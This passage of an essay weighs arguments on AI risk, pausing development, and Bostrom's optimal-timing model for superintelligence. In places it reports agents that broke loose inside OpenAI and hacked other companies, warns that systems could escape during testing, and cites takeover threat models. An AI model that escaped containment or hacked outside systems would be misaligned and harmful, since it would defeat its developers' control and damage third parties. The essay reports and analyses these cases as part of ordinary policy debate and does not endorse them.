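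Pinker (2026) replied again on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, noting that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical summary of the exchange, credits Pinker with calling such figures "moods with decimal points". If the figures are only moods, they can't show whether the fear is justified or excessive. Robbins also picks out a more useful disagreement. Pinker thinks people are safer because humans supply the chips and electricity that AI depends on, while Alexander expects humans to hand over that control themselves. Both are predictions that events could prove wrong.

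Alexander and Pinker's quarrel about character is separate from the question of how dangerous AI is. Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or helping others to say, that people fear AI because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that they are paranoid. He called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable". Pinker denied ever insulting Alexander and asked him not to confuse attacks on ideas with attacks on people. Both joked about duels, in which a man who refused a challenge risked being thought a coward, and Pinker said he would fire his pistol into the ground. Calling people paranoid comes close to calling them cowards, and anyone who makes either charge is assuming that the danger is small.

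Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that there is no standard argument for critics to answer. They founded Mechanize, a company that its own critics accuse of helping to destroy the world. If nothing that happened could make a person less afraid, that would be a good sign that the fear came from temperament. Some of the warnings, however, make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Alexander helped to write "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025 that named 2027 as the most likely year for the decisive advances, though the team's median estimates were somewhat later. If those years pass without such advances, a reasonable believer should become less afraid. A believer who kept moving the date instead would give critics evidence that the fear came from temperament.

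### Danger to oneself and danger to others

Aristotle's brave man faces a danger to himself. Accepting a risk on behalf of eight billion people is a different kind of act, and the same person can do both. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) remembers a colleague, Stirling Colgate, who risked his own life by teaching himself to fly so that he could chase tornadoes and fire rockets full of instruments into them. Decades earlier, Colgate had run the diagnostic team for Castle Bravo, an American test of a thermonuclear bomb in 1954. The designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had misunderstood how one form of lithium would behave. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation and killed some of them, though the number is disputed. If the designers had known of that danger and gone ahead, it would have been strange to praise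 their courage, since the danger fell mostly on other people.

Leaders sometimes deserve praise for accepting a risk to others. A health minister who approves a vaccine in an epidemic, knowing that a few people will have severe reactions, may be acting bravely. But her courage lies in facing what could happen to her, such as disgrace or the loss of her job. The risk to patients tests her judgement and compassion. The head of an AI company may likewise need courage to face lawsuits and public hatred, but the chance of killing everyone else doesn't make the decision to go ahead any braver.

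People who refuse to gamble on advanced AI often think of themselves as guardians. Suppose someone offers the trustee of a child's inheritance a bet with a 90% chance of multiplying the money tenfold and a 10% chance of losing all of it. She might take the bet with some of her own savings, but hardly anyone would call her timid for refusing it on the child's behalf, because the child would have to live with the loss.

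But guardians can also be too cautious. A trustee who kept a child's money in a drawer for twenty years would be failing the child, and so would a guardian who refused a dangerous operation for a fatally ill child because she could not bear to be responsible. Techno-optimists think humanity is like the sick child, since without advanced AI everyone now alive will eventually die of something. They can add that adults are not wards and that nobody appointed AI researchers to look after them. That is fair, but the same objection applies to the people who build AI, since they also make a choice for everyone else without being appointed. Guardianship therefore explains why a person might properly be more careful with others' lives than with their own, but not how careful they should be.

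Accelerationists reply that builders share the danger, since a superintelligence that killed everyone would kill its engineers and investors too. This rebuts the charge that builders are hiding behind other people, and it means they have a strong reason to take care. But a drunk driver shares the danger with his passengers and is still reckless. Builders also stand to gain much more money and fame than most of the people who share the risk, so they may accept a bet that others would reject.

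Members of e/acc also have trouble claiming courage, because they generally think the risk of extinction is negligible. Someone who walks across a frozen lake believing the ice is a metre thick may well be right, but doesn't need bravery to do it. Researchers who think the danger is large and keep building are a harder case. They may be brave if their presence makes the work safer and they expect to suffer for insisting on safety. They may also be rash, if they have simply persuaded themselves that their company will be more careful than its rivals.

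### What it costs to give a warning

Cowards usually act to protect themselves, so accepting a loss in order to speak is evidence against the charge. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares, according to Alexander. He kept the shares because OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists reported it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and probably gave up millions. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. In posts reprinted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and that senior people at the companies sounded calmer in the press than in private.

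Others risked less by speaking up. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI full time. He was 75 and already among the most honoured scientists in his field, so he had less to lose than a researcher of Coxon's age. By September 2026 the risk had fallen for everyone, because many people were speaking up. In *AI 185 preference cascade*, thezvi wrote that people were finally admitting that AI might well kill everyone, and that after Coxon's resignation the number doing so had gone from a few to a great many. Chief executives also risked little by endorsing a slowdown that would bind their competitors too.

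People who warn about AI can be attacked for it, but they can also be paid for it. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) describes long social media threads meant to "expose" former employees, and accusations that they belong to a paid influence campaign. He thinks industry insiders and political groups do much to spread these attacks, but he concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to publicize their message about AI risk. Anyone who works for such a group would lose more by deciding that AI isn't dangerous than by saying they fear it.

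Critics who suspect that cautious people are anxious by temperament are sometimes right. Alexander, who defends Dario Amodei's sincerity, says Amodei was already discussing the danger in 2013, when he did not work in technology. But Alexander also describes the Amodei of the OpenAI years as "anxious to the point of paranoia" about releasing the company's work. That fits a timid man fairly well. It would also fit a man who saw a real danger earlier than his colleagues, and the release of one harmless model doesn't show which he was.

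Someone who gives up money to warn others is probably sincere, but people have given up far more for false beliefs. The sacrifice may also be smaller than it looks, because Kokotajlo thinks there is about an 80 percent chance that AI will kill everyone, and shares are worth less to someone who doubts he will live to spend the money. The same test applies to the accusers. An investor who calls for speed may believe every word, but he gives up nothing by saying it. LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, also gives up nothing by not worrying, though he could still be right.

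### Anders and Jonas on the duty to be afraid

Two German-born philosophers went further and argued that people sometimes ought to be afraid. One, Günther Anders, was writing about nuclear weapons. In *The Obsolescence of Human Beings* (1956), he argued that people can now make things whose effects they cannot imagine. They can mourn one death and perhaps picture ten, but a hundred thousand deaths move them no more than ten. On his view, people who feel calm about the bomb have failed to grasp what it can do. In *Theses for the Atomic Age* (1962), he called for the courage to be afraid and to frighten others as well. He wanted frightened people to ignore anyone who called them cowards and to go into the streets instead of the shelters. Above all, he wanted them to fear for later generations.

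Anders was right that people may feel too little fear as easily as too much, and this matters for a danger as abstract as superintelligence. But he wrote after Hiroshima, when nobody doubted what the weapons could do. His advice to ignore the charge of cowardice would apply equally to a false alarm, since people who follow it will ignore the charge even when it is correct. Frightening other people may not help them, either. Pinker thinks predictions of doom may be counterproductive, and Gardels thinks the AI companies' admissions of danger have made the public more anxious.

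Hans Jonas treated fear as a way to discover what matters, a method he called the "heuristics of fear". In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) he argued that people recognise evils more easily than goods, and often learn what they value by imagining its loss. Someone who has never thought about privacy may learn its value by imagining life without it. Jonas concluded that when an action could do vast and irreversible harm, those who decide should give more weight to the gloomy forecast than to the hopeful one. His model of responsibility was a parent with a newborn child, which brings him close to the guardian argument. He would let a statesman stake everything to prevent a supreme evil that people could not live with, but never to win a supreme good, since they can live without it.

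Jonas's rule gives no clear answer when inaction could also end in disaster. AI might kill everyone, but a pandemic that better AI could have stopped might also kill a great many people, so people have to go back to comparing probabilities. As a rough guide, the median expert on the panel in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* attributes about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30 percent if it is slow. The other dangers are therefore too large to ignore. But Jonas's rule still applies to people who would accept a risk of extinction merely to become richer.

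### Does it matter if a belief comes from fear?

Even if critics could prove that fear led someone to believe AI is dangerous, it would be a mistake to conclude that the belief is false. Philosophers call this mistake the genetic fallacy, which means judging a belief by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. A nervous passenger who keeps staring at a plane's wing may be the first to notice a crack. Her nerves explain why she was looking, but an engineer would have to examine the wing to find out whether the crack is there.

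The origin of a belief matters more when nobody can check the evidence for it. If a reader accepts a 50 percent estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe only because an expert gave it, the expert's anxious temperament is a reason to trust the estimate less, and so is the fact that all the expert's friends think the same. These are reasons to look for other evidence, but not to assume that the true figure is low. Neither is a reason to distrust arguments and incidents that readers can check for themselves.

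Attributing concern about AI to money, like attributing it to fear, doesn't show that the concern is mistaken. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, sees the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a story imposed by the AI industry. Alexander replies that researchers with no ties to the big companies are just as worried as those who work there, and the 2024 survey, in which most respondents were academics, supports him. But even if the industry had invented the danger to sell its products, the claim could happen to be true, and someone would still have to find out whether the industry's systems can be controlled.

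## Is it small-minded to hold back from building superintelligence?

Someone who is calm about AI may still prefer not to build superintelligence, because the world already seems good enough or because the project seems too big for human beings. Techno-optimists object to this attitude too, and they can do so without showing that anyone is afraid.

### The appeal to greatness

Andreessen's manifesto borrows the Last Man from Nietzsche's *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*. Zarathustra describes this comfortable creature to a crowd to disgust them, but the crowd shouts that it wants to become him. A techno-optimist can say that a rich society that turned down superintelligence would be making the crowd's choice, giving up perhaps the greatest thing humans could ever do, in order to keep what it has.

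A second argument holds that halting AI is itself dangerous. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares a pause on AI today to a pause on electricity in 1880, which would also have stopped most later technologies because they came to depend on it. A society that halted AI would also have to face pandemics and other disasters without it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, reports a longer-term version of this argument, in which people ask whether humanity should never build powerful AI and simply die when the sun swallows the Earth.

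The comparison with electricity is a fair reason to expect a long pause to have serious downsides. The same essay is less convincing when it says major technologies have always destroyed what people thought of as the world, as farming did for hunter-gatherers. Farming ended a way of life, often brutally, but people were still around afterwards to judge whether the change had been worth it.

The charge of wanting too little also doesn't fit some of the people it is aimed at. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that superintelligence, if people could steer it, could bring a degree of abundance and flourishing that would be impossible without it. Bourgon wants those benefits but doubts that anyone can achieve them yet. The charge better fits someone who would refuse superintelligence even after good evidence that it was safe.

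### Would a pause ever end?

An ambitious person can wait for a better moment if one is coming. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 30 November, wolajacy argues that one probably isn't. The essay assumes that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. It claims that only two basic forces drive AI forward: Moore's law, the long-run tendency of computing to become cheaper, and growing investment. According to wolajacy, recent progress no longer looks exponential after accounting for the increase in companies' spending. That spending depends on momentum, the cost of debt and market sentiment. If a pause broke the momentum, investors would leave and be hard to win back, and the field would enter an "AI winter", a period in which funding and interest collapse.

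As evidence that investors panic easily, wolajacy cites the recent crisis over Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, writes in *AI #196* (2026) that the market fell so far that President Trump intervened to have Huang reinstated.

Grace had taken the opposite view three weeks earlier in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She thinks the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time is low, and finds the worry so strange that she wonders whether she is missing something. She compares it to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they could never get warm again. If superintelligence is so valuable, she argues, people are unlikely to forget about it. She adds that those who worry about this assume people today are far more capable of acting than their successors, and accept huge downsides to keep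 the decision with people today.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on who is right. Suppose, very generously to wolajacy, that never building superintelligence would be as bad as extinction. Suppose also that building it now carries a 10 percent risk of extinction and that a pause would cut the risk to 2 percent. Waiting is then the better bet only if the chance of never restarting is below about 8 percent, since 98 percent of 92 percent is roughly the 90 percent chance of success from building now. If the risk is instead the 50 percent that Geoffrey Irving gives in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), and a pause would cut it to 10 percent, waiting is better even if the chance of never restarting is as high as 44 percent. The assumption about never building superintelligence is surely too generous, because a world without it would still contain billions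 of lives worth living. If that world were worth half as much as a success, the 8 percent in the first case would become about 16 percent.

The argument about investment also seems to support a long delay more than a permanent one. By wolajacy's own account, Moore's law would continue after investors left. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $10 million in twenty years, which a medium-sized company could afford. For superintelligence never to arrive, progress in computing would also have to stop, or governments would have to keep banning its development.

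Some advocates of a pause do want governments to be able to do that. In *Against SURA* (2026), Scott Alexander describes a global pause that he hopes would last for decades, and that its supporters might "fortify" so that it could last indefinitely. Joep Meindertsma, the founder of the campaign group PauseAI, told Clearer Thinking that the group wants the largest models paused until developers can make AI that is provably safe. That condition is a better reason to worry about a permanent pause than the mood of the stock market, because nobody knows whether such a proof is possible, and without one the pause might never end.

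Grace's earlier essay also contains evidence against her. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but Grace points out that nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She tells the story to show that economic forces are weaker than people think, but it also shows that people can neglect something enormously valuable for a decade. Superintelligence is much harder to overlook, since some of the world's largest companies are trying to build it, so a ban that stays in place after the reasons for it are gone is more likely than neglect.

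Evidence about how investors respond when a company slows down could settle more of this dispute. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, according to Michael Parekh in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), who cites Reuters. So a delay does not always drive investors away, but a few weeks at one company is a weak test of an industry-wide pause of several years. It would also help to know how much AI improves when spending stays flat. If researchers can get large gains from better methods alone, progress depends less on investors than wolajacy believes.

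How easily a pause could end also depends on its design. Meindertsma explained that the six-month pause campaigners proposed in 2023 would have left models already in use legal, so companies could have kept earning money from them. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Irving defends a pause in which a single company moves its staff to safety research and products, and resumes training if its rivals do not follow. A company that kept its customers and researchers could restart far more easily than one that had collapsed. Historians could also count how many past moratoria ended, and study why. The moratorium that geneticists organised on recombinant DNA in the 1970s gave way to research guidelines. On present evidence, Grace is probably right that a pause would not last for ever, but a delay of decades is a real possibility.

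### Is safe superintelligence within human power?

Aquinas held that refusing a great task is pusillanimous only if one could carry it out, and that attempting it is presumptuous if one could not, even with help. Everyone in this dispute agrees that superintelligence would be great in the sense of enormous, but they disagree about whether humans can build it safely.

Members of e/acc see hardly any problem with building superintelligence. Dario Amodei of Anthropic is more guarded. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, quotes him as saying that he believes AI can be built safely and that the company would stop if it no longer believed this. Lifland replies that nobody is just a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, meaning how to make it reliably have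 the aims its makers intend, even allowing for the companies' plans to use AI to speed up safety research. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano says AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and that Christiano thinks companies should pause until alignment and security are much better.

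Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give the firmest no to this question. Soares told Clearer Thinking that if companies keep using present methods to grow ever smarter AIs, and those AIs turn out to have strange drives of their own, the AIs will rearrange the world for their own purposes and people will die as a side effect. He thinks early signs of such drives are already visible. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) add that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, two months before they hacked other companies.

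Amodei and Lifland disagree less than they seem to. Believing that safe AI is possible doesn't require believing that a company could build a safe superintelligence this year, and Amodei wants the law to require outside testing and a waiting period before a new model helps to build the next. Apart from the accelerationists, the main parties seem to agree that the industry could not safely build superintelligence at full speed now, though they differ over how much time and help it would need. If they are right, it is not small-minded to hold back for now.

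People usually find out whether they can do something by trying it. A climber who is unsure about a mountain can attempt it and turn back. If the first failure with superintelligence could leave no chance to try again, developers have to learn from weaker systems instead, and OpenAI failed to contain one of those, the agents that hacked other companies in July. But Aquinas also blames people who don't know what they can do because they were too lazy to find out. A government that banned frontier AI and then funded no safety research would deserve some of that blame.

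But time may not increase this ability. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), Ben Landau-Taylor complains that people who want to buy time never explain why slower development would lead to wiser decisions. He thinks American institutions are becoming less competent, so a delay of five or ten years would leave a worse government in charge of the attempt. He doubts that superintelligence is coming soon, but says that if he were convinced it was, he would want it sooner. His main recommendation is to repair the institutions, which would help whenever superintelligence came. That is sensible, but his argument is more about governments than engineering. Researchers could learn a lot about controlling AI in ten years even if governments got worse.

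Waiting also has to be possible. Nikola Jurkovic, in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026), puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows down. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, says that safe development requires developers to be able to make new capabilities safe, judge how risky they are, and hold back when safety demands it. If he is right, developers need the ability to stop in order to succeed, and someone with great ambitions for AI has a reason to want that ability, because it makes harder projects reasonable to attempt.

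### Is it defeatist to call restraint impossible?

Grace's 2022 essay turned the charge of small-mindedness on people who fear extinction from AI but dismiss the idea of stopping it. She imagined a group of them trying to design a perfectly good, godlike AI and giving up after a decade and a half. When someone suggests stopping the dangerous AI instead, they reply that they may be arrogant but are not deluded enough to think they could coordinate that many people. Grace did not insist that a slowdown would work, though her first guess was that people should probably try. She felt most strongly that they should not be so ambitious about engineering and so easily discouraged about politics.

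She supports this with a long list of technologies that people have held back out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning. She says countries barely pursue human genetic modification, although it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement against it. A scientist in China who edited babies' genes went to prison. She also argues that coordination doesn't always need a world government. Almost everyone avoids wearing Victorian clothes in the street, even people who find them more beautiful, and almost everyone avoids eating sand because they can see that it would do them no good. The sand comparison supports her argument only if the danger of AI becomes about as obvious as the drawbacks of eating sand, and experts' estimates of that danger differ widely.

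Events since then have partly supported her. Alexander recalls that people working on AI safety gave a global pause little chance until about 2023, when ChatGPT made the public pay attention. He thinks they were right to become more hopeful, but that many are now too hopeful and neglect plans for a world in which the race continues. Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI* that when Amodei called for pacing on 12 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed by that night.

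Amodei still calls a pause infeasible while believing that people can build safe AI, which is close to the combination Grace mocked. But he gives a reason, that authoritarian states must not get there first, and he also thinks a pause is undesirable because of AI's benefits. He may be wrong on both points, but that wouldn't make him a defeatist.

People who doubt that international restraint can work worry that careless companies and countries may overtake careful ones that slow down. Parekh says that Washington and Beijing did not join the executives in September. Compliance is also hard to check. *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* is fairly optimistic, and suggests that a detailed public statement could make outsiders 75 percent confident that Google DeepMind had stopped frontier work. But it says that 95 percent would be hard to reach, and accepts that somebody, somewhere, would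 carry on in secret. Grace's examples are easier cases in this respect, since a country that secretly cloned people would gain little over its rivals for many years.

Landau-Taylor thinks campaigning for restraint makes matters worse. He says that Yudkowsky's warnings inspired the founders of OpenAI, and that DeepMind's founder met his first investor at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute. If campaigners now persuade the US government that AI will decide humanity's future, he expects the government to develop AI for the military, as it has done with other powerful technologies for a hundred years.

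These obstacles make restraint difficult, but people can work on them, for example by inventing ways to inspect data centres. Someone who has tried to solve them and failed has better grounds for calling restraint impossible than someone who never tried. A failed attempt at restraint would also usually do less harm than a failed attempt at safe superintelligence, which might kill everyone, because a treaty that collapses only wastes years of diplomacy. The exception is the case Landau-Taylor describes, in which the campaign for a treaty convinces governments that they have to win the race.

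## How many lives would a delay cost?

Even a pause that ended on time could lead to deaths if AI would otherwise have produced cures sooner. Andreessen says that any deceleration will lead to deaths but gives no number. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to make human extinction from AI a subject of academic study, has made the most detailed attempt to supply one. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive, and his answer is often "soon", even if there is a considerable chance that it will kill them all.

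### The surgery analogy

Bostrom objects to comparing the building of superintelligence to Russian roulette, as some opponents do, because someone who refuses to play that game is safe and humanity isn't. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and everyone else alive today will die within some decades. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, she can expect to live for a few more months, with a small risk of dying each day. She could die during the operation, but if it works she will have many more years in better health.

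The analogy corrects the mistake of treating a world without superintelligence as free of risk. But when a patient dies in surgery, her children and the rest of the world survive her, whereas superintelligence could kill them too if it went wrong.

Bostrom's first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He adopts a person-affecting view, which in his paper means counting only the interests of people who already exist. Launching gives them more expected life, adjusted for its quality, if

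x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. The yearly risk of dying is m₀ without superintelligence and m₁ after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. Someone who faces the same risk m every year can expect to live another 1/m years, so the formula's condition is that (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ is greater than q₀/m₀.

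Bostrom puts average remaining life expectancy today at 40 years, which makes m₀ equal to 1/40. He supposes that superintelligence would deliver rejuvenation treatments that keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average, dying mostly from accidents and violence. If life gets longer but no better, the limit on x is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent, so a launch with a 90 percent chance of killing everyone would still increase life expectancy.

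The limit is as high as 97 percent mainly because of the 1,400-year life expectancy. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or one third. It would rise to two thirds if life also became twice as good. Bostrom told a critic on LessWrong that the model shows only that life expectancy would increase at risks up to 97 percent, not that such a risk is acceptable.

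### How long to wait

Few advocates of caution want to choose between now and never. They want time to make AI safer, so Bostrom next lets the risk fall by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances. Waiting then reduces the chance that everyone dies at the launch, but more people die of other causes before it. In the simplest version, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

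(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety research cuts the risk by only 1 percent a year, this threshold is 69 percent, because waiting achieves so little that people might as well take their chances. If research cuts the risk by 90 percent a year, the threshold is 1 percent, but a risk that starts at 50 percent gets there in under two years. Very slow and very fast progress therefore both favour an early launch. The long delays lie in between, where waiting helps but takes time.

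The table gives Bostrom's best delays when the risk starts at 50 percent. Each column after the second keeps the changes made in the column before it.

| Yearly cut in risk | Simplest model | 3% discount rate | Life after launch twice as good | Risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Never launch | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | 29.1 years | Launch at once | 4.4 years |
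| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

Discounting gives benefits less weight the further off they are. At 3 percent a year, 1,400 years of expected life are worth about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth about 18. The risk limit in the now-or-never choice falls from 97 percent to 44 percent, so a risk that stays at 50 percent now rules out ever launching. Making life after the launch twice as good raises the limit to 72 percent.

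Bostrom accounts for risk aversion because most people don't value their thousandth year as much as their next one. He notes that few would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot. He takes the degree of risk aversion from studies in health economics, and it lengthens the delays only modestly. But that degree is mild. Someone with exactly that much risk aversion, and no discounting of future years, would accept the coin toss if winning multiplied their remaining life by slightly more than two and a half. I doubt many healthy forty-year-olds would accept that bet.

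Even in the risk-averse version, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the best choice is to wait 8.4 years and then launch with a 20.6 percent chance of killing everyone.

Bostrom's model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its constant death rate of 1/40 gives the right average lifespan, but it means that 2.5 percent of people die every year from the start. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people actually die each year, or 0.76 percent, because most people are not yet old. The model therefore makes a short delay look more than three times as deadly as it is. In the simplest version, with a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's best delay is eight months. Using 0.76 percent in the same formula makes it about eleven years, or a little less if the ageing of the present population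 is included. The correction matters less once discounting and better living standards are included. With the same risk and rate of progress, the best choice then changes from launching immediately to waiting a little over two years. If the starting risk is only 5 percent, launching immediately remains the best choice in both versions.

### Fast development and a short pause

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system that is ready to become superintelligent, because they can then test that system and use it to help with the research. He supposes that the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years and by 25 percent over the following year, which cuts it by nearly half in about sixteen months. After that, progress slows because the easy problems have been solved.

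If so, a month of waiting adds the most safety just after the system exists and before its developers release it widely. With a 20 percent starting risk, the best pause in most of Bostrom's scenarios lasts about four to sixteen months. When he also lets the decision-maker speed up the earlier years of development, doing so is often best, because those years add less safety for each life lost. He sums up this strategy of building fast and then pausing as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, the system would normally take five years to build, and the best plan is to build it immediately if possible, pause for sixteen months, and launch 3.7 years ahead of the original date.

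The recommendation depends on the assumed burst of progress, for which the figures are only illustrative. It also depends on developers keeping control of the system while they study it. In July, OpenAI did not keep control of agents far short of superintelligence. If a system could escape during testing, much of the danger would come before the planned pause, and hurrying to build it would be a poor way to improve safety.

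Bostrom also considers safety tests that reveal how dangerous a system is. The decision-maker should then follow a policy instead of setting a fixed date, launching soon if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. A medical advance that didn't need superintelligence would also strengthen the case for waiting. If people became confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90 percent within five years, Bostrom thinks a fifty-year delay might make sense, because most people alive today could expect to outlive the delay. He doesn't estimate how likely such an advance is, which several readers on LessWrong considered a serious gap.

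Bostrom adds that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. Nobody can simply choose when superintelligence arrives, and a badly run pause could do harm. It might come too early and discredit later warnings. If chips and methods kept improving during the pause, AI could also advance suddenly when it ended. Bostrom is least worried about a pause in which a leading company uses its head start for safety work, because that pause ends when a rival catches up.

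### Priority to the worse off

The best launch date differs from person to person. Suppose that waiting nine years would cut the risk from a launch from 50 percent to 20 percent. A healthy twenty-year-old should want to wait. A patient with two years to live would almost certainly die before then, whereas an immediate launch would give her an even chance of a long life. People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch.

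Many moral philosophers are prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that prioritarians should want superintelligence sooner than people who count everyone's benefits equally would. He points out that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

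One could reply that people who have reached seventy have had a full life and lose little by dying. Prioritarians who believed this would favour the young, and therefore a longer delay. Bostrom answers that extra years look unattractive in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. Old people also value their lives more than others suppose. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

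This is the best argument that caution fails the people who most need help, and comfortable people who can wait should take it seriously. But it depends on ranking people by how badly off they would be without superintelligence. If the launch failed, the worst-off people would be small children, who would have had hardly any life. A prioritarian who looks at how lives actually turn out, instead of at people's prospects beforehand, would give those deaths extra weight, which would favour waiting. The argument also works only if the poor would receive the treatments.

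### Barnett's case for acceleration

Unlike Bostrom, Matthew Barnett, a founder of Mechanize, says that companies should speed up. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he bases his case mainly on faster medical progress and greater prosperity for the billions of people alive today. He focuses on them because, he argues, nobody can predict the effects of a policy over millions of years. He points out that experts disagree about what a housing law will do in twenty years, and that few people would accept a devastating war now for its supposed benefits in the distant future.

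He also argues that an AI able to exterminate humanity would need extraordinary scientific abilities, and that the same abilities could cure ageing. So he thinks anyone who takes the danger seriously should take the benefits equally seriously.

Barnett would accept a one-year delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because he thinks nearly a billion people would die in that decade whom faster medical progress might have saved. At today's death rate, about 620 million people would die in ten years, though an ageing population will push the rate up.

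He ends up favouring acceleration because he thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would hardly reduce the risk. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong. AI models have likewise become better at doing what users want. This is a good reason to release and study ordinary AI systems, but a weaker one for releasing superintelligence, because people might not survive the first failure. The symmetry also has a limit, because whether an AI cured people or killed them would depend on its aims.

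Barnett's comparison of delays and risks is reasonable, and many cautious people could accept it while disagreeing about the numbers. It is hard to reconcile with the view that every delay is murder, because he names a delay he would support.

### Who gets the extra years?

Both arguments mostly use totals and averages. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader asked what would happen if only 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years. Average remaining life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and the largest risk worth taking would be about one in 80,000.

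If a tenth of the world's people got the treatment, the average would rise to 176 years, and the now-or-never formula would allow a 77 percent risk of killing everyone. The other nine-tenths would face that risk and gain nothing. So the stronger objection is that an average can be high even when most people lose. Bostrom discusses who would benefit from an earlier launch, but leaves aside the wider question of who would get the benefits.

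Another reader imagined a deal that would certainly kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent very long lives. In the simplest model, the deal is as good as a gamble with a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and a 3 percent chance that everyone lives very long. Most people would find the deal monstrous, and the gamble may be even worse, since it would probably leave nobody to continue the human race. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that many people care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances. Those are good replies, but they rely on moral considerations that his formula leaves out.

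### What people value besides years of life

Olle Häggström, who has written about AI risk for many years and credits Bostrom with influencing him, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom counts people's future well-being and mostly ignores their actual preferences. He expects that most people would not accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, an objection that would apply even if the sums were right.

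Readers on LessWrong added that people want their children to flourish and the human race to continue, and that many want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom does consider love for relatives, but he argues that its effects roughly cancel out, since old people may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake and young people may want speed for their grandparents' sake. He replied that a wish for humanity to survive belonged in a separate analysis, which he had not written.

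Concern for future generations makes a large difference to the results. One reader reran the simplest model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the delay grew from eight months to eleven years. Those people could still expect to live about 1,008 years, instead of 1,120.

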